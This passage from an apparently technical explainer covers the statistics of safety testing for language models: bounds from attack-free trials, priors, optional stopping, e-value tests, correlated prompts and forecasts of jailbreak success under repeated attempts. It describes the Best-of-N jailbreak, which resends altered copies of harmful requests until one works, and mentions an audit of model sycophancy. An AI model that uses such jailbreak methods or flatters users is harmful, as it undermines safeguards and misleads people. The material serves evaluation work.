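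The noninformative priors also don't match anyone's beliefs. Each puts half its weight on rates above 50%, but no radiologist thought the new agent had an even chance of harming most patients. Winkler and colleagues instead use the old agent's reaction rate, 0.15%, as the prior mean and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. When they kept the same mean but varied the strength of the prior, the bound never exceeded 0.4%.

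Most of that improvement comes from the prior. Someone testing a patched jailbreak could use a prior in the same way if there were good records of how often patched jailbreaks start working again, but a developer's confidence in its own patch is a poor substitute. A reader who doesn't share the prior has no reason to accept the bound, so a team that reports a Bayesian figure should also report the prior and the raw counts.

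Upper bounds can also mislead when they are used in a further calculation. A newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first child to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at about 2% using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false-alarm rate, but about 5% using the average of a sensible posterior, so the supposedly cautious bound made the danger look smaller. The same problem arises when a judge model that has never raised a false alarm flags a response. Someone who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss the flag.

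### How much a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur asks how much a test in which every attack fails should shift belief between two specific hypotheses. She measures this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. She compares a worrying attack success rate with half that rate, because safety reports most often announce a 50% reduction.

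The main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. If the attack's true success rate is 0.1%, all 520 attempts will fail 59% of the time. If the rate is 0.05%, they will all fail 77% of the time. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44% after seeing every attempt fail.

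At higher rates the same test is quite informative. The likelihood ratio is roughly e^(−*np*/2), so shifting the odds by a factor of *f* takes about 2 × ln(*f*)/*p* trials. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, and AdvBench has enough. It takes 4,602 at 0.1% and about 46,000 at 0.01%. The shift to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

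Any budget therefore implies a rate below which clean results provide too little evidence of safety. Kaur calls the largest shift that a single result can produce within a budget the *evidential ceiling*. With a budget of at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even double the odds in favor of safety when the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such rates, she advises finding other kinds of evidence rather than building bigger benchmarks.

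This limit is consistent with the rule of three, by which 100,000 clean trials put the rate below 3 in 100,000. A clean test always gives an upper bound on the rate, but distinguishing a small rate from half that rate is harder, and all of Kaur's numbers depend on choosing that comparison. Comparing 0.1% with 0.01% instead of 0.05% would reduce the trials needed for a tenfold shift in the odds from 4,602 to about 2,560.

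The choice matters even more for her comparison between a clean result and a single success. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one success favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result favors the lower one by 1.30, so the success is only slightly stronger evidence. If the alternative is 0.01% instead, one success favors the 0.1% rate by a factor of 6.3. If the alternative is that the attack is truly dead, with a rate of zero, one real success refutes it.

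For a test of 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that a single success is stronger evidence than a clean result (no successes) when the worrying rate is below 0.133%, and weaker evidence above that. For *n* prompts, the crossing point is about 0.69/*n*. She concludes that a clean result can outweigh a reproduced failure of the model, but this needs a qualification that she mentions only briefly. When the worrying rate is more than twice the crossing point, a single success is also evidence for *safety*. A rate of 1% would produce about five successes in 520 trials on average, and a rate of 0.5% between two and three, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. In her example at 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one success, but both results favor the lower rate. The clean result outweighs a success that is evidence against safety only when the worrying rate is between 0.133%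 and 0.267%.

Kaur's analysis also covers skilled attackers, but an expert who sends a hundred prompts, revising each in light of the last response, has run only one trial. That trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign of this kind breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones (she invented the numbers for illustration). If it fails, the odds shift toward safety by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show by itself how much a failure should shift the odds. To measure that rate, testers need a model known to be unsafe, on which they can check that the campaign works. Measuring the success rate against acceptable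 models is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### The precedent from life-critical software

The same arithmetic applies to testing flight software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A test with reasonable error rates needs about three failures, which would take the 10,000 copies 342 years.

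Language models are much quicker to test, because a prompt takes seconds and thousands can run in parallel. Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system can be tested far faster than it is used. But a popular chatbot is used faster than it can be tested. Showing that fewer than one response in a billion is a failure would take three billion trials without a failure, and ChatGPT's users were sending nearly that many prompts every day by mid-2025.

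Engineers hoped to avoid so much testing by combining several programs written by different teams. If three programs each fail once in a thousand inputs and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than it predicts. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can refute independence for unreliable programs but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of three safety filters to estimate how often all three miss an attack also assumes independence.

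Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and patching it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long run without failures.

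A clean record proves little about future failures. If an observer starts with no particular beliefs and a system has run for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t* hours. Similarly, with a uniform prior, after *n* failed attacks the chance that the next *n* will also all fail is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is very close to one half when *n* is large. After 500 refusals in a row, there is still about an even chance that at least one of the next 500 attempts will succeed.

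Strong prior beliefs change the answer, but the answer then depends mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would need to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their examples, that person had to think the chance was already 46 to 50% before the test, so the test barely changed their estimate.

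In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt was now whether to trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each output is right. Judge models raise the same doubt once trials are easy to run in large numbers. Littlewood and Strigini also objected that people were citing them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone is willing to pay for. In 1993 they had described one practical response, which was to design the system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on an unprovable number. Guidance for the British nuclear industry did not allow safety cases to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands,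 so any greater safety had to come from separate protection.

### Stopping when satisfied

All the bounds above assume the team chose the number of trials before testing began. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they like them.

Suppose a team wants to claim that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. It runs 299 trials and will make the claim if the attack fails in all of them. If the attack succeeds once, the team extends the test to 473 trials, where one success is still compatible with the claim. If it succeeds a second time, the team extends the test to 628. Each of these three tests would be valid if it were the only one planned, but the combined procedure is not. If the attack's true success rate is exactly 1%, the team has a 5.0% chance of making the claim at the first stage, 7.6% by the second and 9.3% by the third. If it were willing to keep extending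 the test forever, it would be certain to make the claim eventually, though that might take extremely long.

Restarting the count after each success is worse. An attack that works 1% of the time produces a run of 299 failures after about 1,900 trials on average, so a team that keeps testing will eventually get one. Restarting may be legitimate, for instance when the developer has just patched the defense. But if the patches don't help, every new test has another 5% chance of passing by luck, so the final report should include the number of earlier tests.

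Other fields have the same problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulates studies that compare two groups with no difference between them. The simulated researchers checked their data up to 100 times, stopping as soon as the result was significant at the 5% level, and announced a difference in 37.6% of the studies.

### A test that allows looking

Some tests remain valid however often the team looks at the results. They can be understood as a betting game. A skeptic claims that the attack's success rate is at least *p*₀, say 1%. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the claim, one trial at a time, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly *p*₀. If the skeptic is right, the tester can't make money on average and is unlikely ever to get rich, so getting rich is evidence that the skeptic is wrong.

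To place the bets, the tester picks a lower rate *p*₁ as a rival hypothesis. After each failed attack the capital is multiplied by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀), which is slightly more than one. After each successful attack it is multiplied by *p*₁/*p*₀, which is less than one. If the true rate is *p*₀, the average factor is

*p*₀ × *p*₁/*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) = *p*₁ + 1 − *p*₁ = 1,

so the bet is fair, and if the true rate is higher the tester loses on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the capital has at most a one-in-twenty chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars. The tester can check after every trial, stop at 20 and reject the skeptic's claim with 95% confidence.

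The capital at any moment is a running likelihood ratio, the probability of all the results so far under *p*₁ divided by their probability under *p*₀. Statisticians call this an *e-value*, a quantity that can't be negative and averages at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, note that this version is the sequential test Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, without the boundary at which Wald would have given up. They add that a test can resume after it has stopped. If one team runs out of money with its capital at 8, another can publish further trials and continue multiplying from 8.

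*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives an example with robots that must not get too close to obstacles. The claim to be rejected is that a robot comes closer than predicted at least 10% of the time. Each step without such an event multiplies the capital by 1.05, and each event multiplies it by 0.55, which amounts to betting that the rate is 5.5%. The capital passes 20 after 62 steps in a row without an event.

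### Betting on "never"

The most extreme bet sets *p*₁ to zero, which stakes all the capital on the attack never succeeding. After *n* failed attacks the capital is 1/(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ falls to 0.05. The rule of three comes from the same equation, so this bet needs about 3/*p*₀ failed attacks, or 299 for a rate of 1%. When every attack fails, a tester who can check the results at any time therefore needs no more attacks than one who fixes the number in advance.

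But one success multiplies the capital by zero, and no number of later failures can restore it. The tester can then never show that the success rate is low, even if the true rate is one in a million. A smaller bet keeps some capital after a success, so the tester can still recover. The table shows how many trials each bet needs to reject a rate of 1%, with and without a successful attack along the way.

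| Bet | Trials needed with no success | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| The attack never succeeds | 299 | Can't recover |
| It succeeds 0.1% of the time | 332 | 587 |
| It succeeds 0.5% of the time | 595 | 734 |
| Half the money on "never", half on 0.1% | 313 | 664 |

The last row shows a hedge, in which the tester splits the dollar evenly between two bets and adds up their earnings. The combined bet is still a fair game. If no attack succeeds, the hedge needs only 14 more trials than the boldest bet, and after one success the tester can keep betting with the other half of the money. Trakas and colleagues similarly average the results of a whole set of bets, so the outcome depends little on any single guess about the true rate.

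A team that was sure it would run exactly 473 trials could tolerate one success with fewer trials than any bet in the table requires. The bets need more trials because they allow the team to stop at any point. Sequential tests also tend to be stricter than necessary. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the e-value method raised a false alarm in 2.2% of studies, although 5% was allowed.

Even when testers are free to stop at any time, they have to choose each bet before seeing the trial's outcome, and the judge has to be right. If the success rate differs between trials, as it will if the attacker changes the attack, reaching 20 dollars rejects only the claim that the rate was at least *p*₀ in every trial. Trakas and colleagues accept that such a certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point in the past, and they add a safety margin in case it has risen since. Drawing every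 attack afresh from one fixed distribution avoids this problem, because each trial then has the same average chance of success.

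## Why are a thousand trials often worth far fewer?

Suppose a team sends each of 100 attack prompts to a model ten times, and none of the 1,000 trials succeeds. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. But if each prompt either always works or never works, the nine repeats of each prompt add no information, so the team has only 100 effective trials and the bound is 3%. Most prompts fall between these two cases, so the evidence is worth somewhere between 100 and 1,000 trials.

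The number of independent trials also depends on the claim. If the team only wants to show that one fixed prompt no longer works, ten fresh responses to that prompt are ten independent trials. But they are correlated as evidence about the attack distribution the prompt was drawn from, because a weak prompt will probably fail all ten times.

### What trials have in common

Prompts can resemble each other in the same way. Testers often write a template and fill it with different requests, and a model that detects the template will refuse every prompt made from it. Different templates may also use the same idea, such as role play, so a developer who trains the model against that idea can block hundreds of prompts at once. A test with a thousand prompts may therefore contain only a handful of distinct attacks.

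*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate how much prompts differ in attack success after accounting for the target model, the attack strategy and the type of harm. The remaining differences have a standard deviation of 1.92 on the log-odds scale. If a typical prompt works 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation stronger works 43% of the time, and one standard deviation weaker works 1.6% of the time.

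Usually all the trials also run on one version of the model. That is fine if the claim covers only that version. But a developer who wants to claim that its models, including next month's update, resist an attack has a sample of only one version, and more trials on that version can't show how much versions differ.

### The design effect

The *intra-class correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same group, such as two responses to one prompt. It is 0 if knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two always agree.

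If a single outcome has variance *v*, the sum of *m* independent outcomes has variance *mv*. Correlation adds ρ*v* for every ordered pair of trials in the group, and there are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs, so the variance becomes

*mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally well:

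effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. In Kaur's example, each template has 25 prompts and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 such prompts are worth about 294 independent ones.

For a single prompt, *n* equals *m*, and as *m* grows the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many trials a given effective size requires. With ρ = 0.1, it takes 81 responses to one prompt to match nine independent trials, and no finite number can match ten. The same limit explains why Zhang and Martinez found so little value in asking one judge for repeated verdicts.

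In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) applied the correction to a finished audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models. The audit's 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts, which Keough had put to eight models under three sets of instructions. With ρ at 0.171, the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size about 1,716, so the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between model generations still held in a test that accounted for the shared prompts.

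At that value of ρ, the 350 prompts are worth at most about 2,050 independent trials, however many responses Keough collected. Even 1,716 is probably too high, because a language model wrote most of the prompts from ten samples per category, and the calculation doesn't account for the similarity between prompts.

### A model in which every prompt has its own success rate

The usual model for such data is the *beta-binomial*. Each prompt *i* has its own success probability *p*ᵢ, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and responses to that prompt succeed independently with probability *p*ᵢ. The average success rate is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

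The correlation follows from the spread of the *p*ᵢ. Two responses to the same prompt both succeed with a probability equal to the average of *p*ᵢ², whereas two responses to different prompts both succeed with probability *p*². The difference between these is the variance of the *p*ᵢ, and it is also the covariance of two responses to one prompt. A single outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so

ρ = Var(*p*ᵢ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

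A beta distribution has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which gives

ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

Two attack distributions with the same average success rate, say 1%, can therefore need very different tests. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, ρ is about 0.01, and fewer than one prompt in 30,000 works more than 10% of the time. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.99, ρ is 0.5. Most prompts then practically never work, while about 0.7% work more than half the time and produce half of all successes. If a team sends 100 prompts ten times each, its 1,000 trials are worth 918 independent trials in the first case and 182 in the second.

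*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this model to describe how jailbreak success rates differ between requests. But the model doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every draw, while many others never succeeded in 100 draws. A single beta distribution could not describe both groups, so the paper modeled a share of requests separately, with a success probability of exactly zero. When the beta distribution doesn't fit, the first formula for ρ still holds, but the second does not.

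### Four flagged prompts out of 328

In Anthropic's disclosure for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a response flagged as harmful. The model gave five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the disclosure leaves out the correlation between responses to the same prompt, so readers can't tell how many independent trials the 1,640 are worth.

If the prompts are independent draws, the 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies to the share of prompts that get flagged when the model answers each one five times. But users receive single responses, and Kaur points out that Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The card says only that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses.

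If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the sample. The true rate per response is at most the share of prompts that get flagged in five tries and at least a fifth of that share, so its interval runs from 0.07% to 3.09%, a nearly 50-fold range. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each of the four prompts would have narrowed the interval without any more testing.

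### A clean sheet with repeated prompts

Now suppose that none of the 1,640 responses had been harmful. The upper bound on the rate per response depends on ρ.

| Assumed ρ | 95% upper bound per response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.40% |
| 1 | 0.91% |

With ρ = 0 the team has 1,640 independent trials, and with ρ = 1 it has 328. The middle row comes from the beta-binomial model. When ρ is 0.5, *a* + *b* equals 1, and the chance that all five responses to a prompt are harmless is

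(1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*/3)(1 − *p*/4)(1 − *p*/5).

The bound is the value of *p* at which this product, raised to the power 328, equals 5%.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the rule of three, because the exact bound assumes a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size is not. The design effect describes how much an average varies, but the chance of seeing no successes depends on more than that. Here the design effect is 3, so the effective sample size is about 547 and the rule of three gives a bound of 0.55%. That is 0.15 percentage points too high, while ignoring the correlation would give a bound 0.22 points too low.

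Because no attack succeeded, the team can't tell which row applies. Estimating ρ means comparing the variation between prompts with the variation within them, and there is no variation of either kind when every outcome is the same. The team could get this result either if each of the 328 prompts had a tiny chance of working or if the attack distribution contained a few prompts that always work and the team drew none of them.

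So a team has to get ρ from somewhere else. It could measure ρ on an older or weaker model that the same attacks sometimes break, then assume that the new model is similar. To avoid assuming anything about ρ, it can use the last row. Keeping only the first response to each prompt leaves 328 trials without a success, and the bound of 0.91% is then valid however correlated the responses to a prompt are. The prompts still have to be independent. If all 328 came from 30 templates, keeping one response per template would leave 30 trials and a bound of 9.5%.

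### Error bars for clustered trials

When there are some successes, the data themselves can supply the correction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists have long used. With *s*ᵢ for the score on trial *i* and *s̄* for the average score, the formula is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different trials in the same cluster. If trials in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

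Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the ordinary error was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34. Effective sample size falls with the square of the standard error, so the questions were worth only about a ninth as many independent ones. On MGSM, which translates the same math questions into several languages, the clustered error was nearly double the ordinary one, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only a tenth larger. It is hard to guess from a benchmark's description how much clustering will matter.

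The method needs many clusters because it uses the clusters in the test to estimate how much clusters differ. In simulations with up to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. If no attack succeeds, every term in the formula is zero, so the error bar has zero width, as the ordinary one does.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model instead, with an overall success rate θ and a number *d* that controls how similar the clusters are. Each cluster's rate comes from a beta distribution with *a* = *d*θ and *b* = *d*(1 − θ), so ρ is 1/(*d* + 1). The computation averages over plausible values of *d* rather than using one estimate. In the simulations, this was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size, but the comparison favored it because the simulated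 data came from the same model. If the defense never failed in the trials, the answer would depend heavily on the prior for *d*. The paper's prior puts half its weight on ρ above 0.59, which is fairly cautious.

These methods also need someone to specify which trials belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used software to group prompts by similarity of meaning. Testing this on four sets of attack prompts and two small open models, they concluded that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The groups largely matched human judgments about which prompts were independent.

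Their method also gives each group equal weight, which changes the estimated success rate as well as its error bar. For one attack type, the rate fell from 31% to about 26% because a large group of similar prompts no longer dominated the average. The interval also shrank, from 22–40% to 24–28%, although a smaller effective sample should widen it. This is probably because the model averages over the groups in the benchmark and doesn't account for groups missing from it, so its intervals are little help in estimating how often new kinds of attack succeed.

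### Planning by the number of sources

A team can do better by planning for clusters before it runs the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision a test loses when its problems come from few sources. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template yields many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

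The correlation within templates was 0.74, so by the standard formula the 100 problems from ten templates were worth about 13 independent ones. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was typically 0.037. Even so, the score on 40 tasks from two projects was about 25% more variable than the score on 40 randomly chosen tasks, so they were worth about 26 randomly chosen ones. Neither benchmark involves attacks, but attack prompts made by filling in templates are more like the math problems, and a team that assumes a low correlation for them should have data to support it.

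Methods that use only the test's own data failed when there were few sources. Qiu resampled whole clusters, which should behave much like clustered standard errors. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two software projects, and never with one project.

Taking ρ from separate data worked much better. On the math problems, a pilot with 15 original questions widened the intervals enough to contain the true score 93% of the time, even with only ten templates. On the programming tasks, published results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. The pilot has to use different sources from the main test. In a first analysis, Qiu had put versions of the same original questions in both, which made one of the corrections look better than it was.

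Qiu also looked at a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, much as ASR@N does for attacks. With ten templates, the widened intervals for this score contained the true value only 76% of the time, so a correction that works for single attempts may not work for repeated ones. The study also does not show that a ρ measured on one model applies to another.

### Dividing a fixed budget

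Suppose a team can afford 3,000 responses and wants to estimate the average success rate over many kinds of attack. It can spend them on new attack families (different ideas), on more prompts within each family, or on more responses to each prompt. For illustration, let the correlation be 0.5 between two responses to one prompt and 0.2 between responses to different prompts in the same family. With *F* families, *P* prompts per family and *K* responses per prompt, the variance of the average, relative to that of a single trial, is

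0.2/*F* + 0.3/(*FP*) + 0.5/(*FPK*).

The effective sample size is one divided by this sum.

| Families | Prompts per family | Responses per prompt | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 33 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 47 |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 49 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 316 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 441 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 1,071 |

Ten families can never be worth more than 50 independent trials here, however many trials the team runs in each. The number of families also limits what the team can conclude when no attack succeeds. If ten independently drawn families all fail, up to 26% of similar families could still produce a success in the same test.

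New families are also the most expensive item, since someone has to invent them, while another response may cost a fraction of a cent. For prompts and responses there is a simple rule. If writing a prompt costs *c* times as much as one response, the number of responses per prompt that gives the most precision for the money is

√(*c* × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

When a prompt costs as much as 100 responses, the best number of responses per prompt is ten if ρ is 0.5 and about six if it is 0.74. When a program generates prompts at almost no cost, one response per prompt is best at either value. Miller considers a case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes ρ one third. Taking two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts instead cuts it by half.

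Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one 100-problem evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only for a team that runs many similar tests or has old results.

Repeated responses are more useful when the goal is something other than estimating the average rate. Larsen's minimum of three responses per prompt is meant for labeling each prompt correctly, and about ten responses raise agreement with the 20-response majority above 97%. A team looking for weak spots also needs repeats, since a prompt that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries and only a 2% chance in one. The team can start with one response to each of many varied prompts, then use the rest of its budget on the prompts that came closest to working. The first round gives a fair estimate of the average rate, but the team should keep the second round out of that estimate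 because it chose those prompts for looking dangerous.

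## How does success grow when an attacker can try again?

If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

For *p* = 1% and 100 attempts, this is 63%. But the formula applies to a single goal, and a benchmark reports an average over many, so two defenses with the same single-attempt ASR of 1% can have quite different ASRs after 100 attempts. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker achieves 63% of goals within 100 attempts. If the attack always succeeds on 1% of goals and never on the rest, the ASR after 100 attempts is still 1%.

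The table shows these two extremes and, between them, the two beta distributions used as examples in the discussion of correlated trials. The average is 1% in every row.

| How success probabilities vary between goals | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Beta, *a* = 1, *b* = 99 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Beta, *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.99 | 1% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
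| 1% of goals always fall, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average ASR, repeated attempts raise success the most when all goals are equally hard. When goals differ in difficulty, a few easy ones account for much of the average, so the others are harder than average. Putting a benchmark's average ASR into the formula therefore overestimates ASR@N. In the last row, it gives 63% instead of 1%.

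The average success rate across goals is enough to predict how often an attacker succeeds if they pick a new goal at random for each attempt and don't care which one works. In every row of the table, this attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The spread across goals matters when the attacker keeps trying for one particular goal.

### Why the surviving share can follow a power law

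Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced the Best-of-N attack, which sends a model many copies of a harmful request, each with random changes such as scrambled letters. They tried up to 10,000 altered copies of each of 159 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. When sent altered copies, it complied with 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

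On most models, −ln(ASR@N) roughly followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to *N* raised to a fixed negative power. When the ASR is high, −ln(ASR@N) nearly equals 1 − ASR@N, the share of goals the attacker has not achieved after *N* attempts. In that range, every tenfold increase in attempts divides this share by about the same number.

This is surprising, because the chance that an attacker has still not achieved a single goal falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential decline for individual goals in the same data and explained how the average can still follow a power law. After *N* attempts, the attacker has achieved most goals with a success probability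 well above 1/*N*, but few of those well below it. The share of goals not yet achieved is therefore roughly the share with a probability below 1/*N*, and it follows a power law if that share shrinks as a power of 1/*N*. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the distribution of probabilities has this shape near zero.

A beta distribution has the right shape, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses it to derive a law for how jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts. The law is part of a forecasting method named SABER. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived the same result for coding and math problems.

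The law follows from the way a beta distribution changes as failures accumulate. Suppose the goals' success probabilities have a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Among goals that have survived *j* attempts, the distribution is again a beta, with parameters *a* and *b* + *j*. The next attempt therefore breaks a share *a*/(*a* + *b* + *j*) of them, and the share of all goals that survive *N* attempts is

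[1 − *a*/(*a* + *b*)] × [1 − *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [1 − *a*/(*a* + *b* + *N* − 1)].

The logarithm of each factor is close to −*a*/(*a* + *b* + *j*) once *j* is large. Adding up 1/(*a* + *b* + *j*) over *N* attempts gives a sum that grows like ln *N*, so the logarithm of the whole product is about −*a* ln *N* plus a constant. Hence

1 − ASR@N ≈ *C* × *N*^(−*a*),

where *C* = Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

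The parameter *a* alone sets how fast the surviving share falls. When *a* is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many survivors. When *a* is 0.37 they leave 43% as many, and when *a* is 0.16 they leave 69%. (One sentence in the SABER paper says that a small *a* makes risk grow quickly, but its formulas imply the opposite.)

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

A team that has made *n* attempts on each goal can estimate ASR@N directly for any *N* up to *n*. For each goal, it calculates the share of all possible groups of *N* attempts that include at least one success. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, this share is 10% for groups of ten and 100% for the full 100.

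Forecasting success beyond the *n* attempts measured requires a model. The simplest approach puts each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If all 100 attempts at a goal failed, its predicted chance of success is zero for any *N*, so this approach usually underestimates the attacker's success.

SABER instead fits the beta-binomial model, choosing the *a* and *b* that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as hard but not impossible. The surviving shares after *n* and *N* attempts both contain the constant *C*, which cancels when one divides them. That leaves

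ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

This version of the method is *anchored* because it starts from a measured value, ASR@*n*. For random text changes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted *a* was 0.37, and the attack succeeded on 83.3% of requests within 200 attempts. The forecast share of requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 16.7% × (200/1,000)^0.37, or 9.2%, so the forecast ASR@1000 is 90.8%. The measured value was 92.6%.

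The main test covered 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The anchored formula's forecasts of ASR@1000, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. The formula can also be inverted to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case, it estimated that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts, and the measured number was 484. In another, the estimate was 382 and the measured number was 320.

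The simple approach is easy to beat because its assumptions exclude the goals that matter most. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared a beta-binomial fit with methods stronger than the simple approach, including the common one of fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales. The straight line often forecast success rates above 100%. One reason is that ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size, but the points on such a curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated and differ in size. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate on coding, math and jailbreak data.

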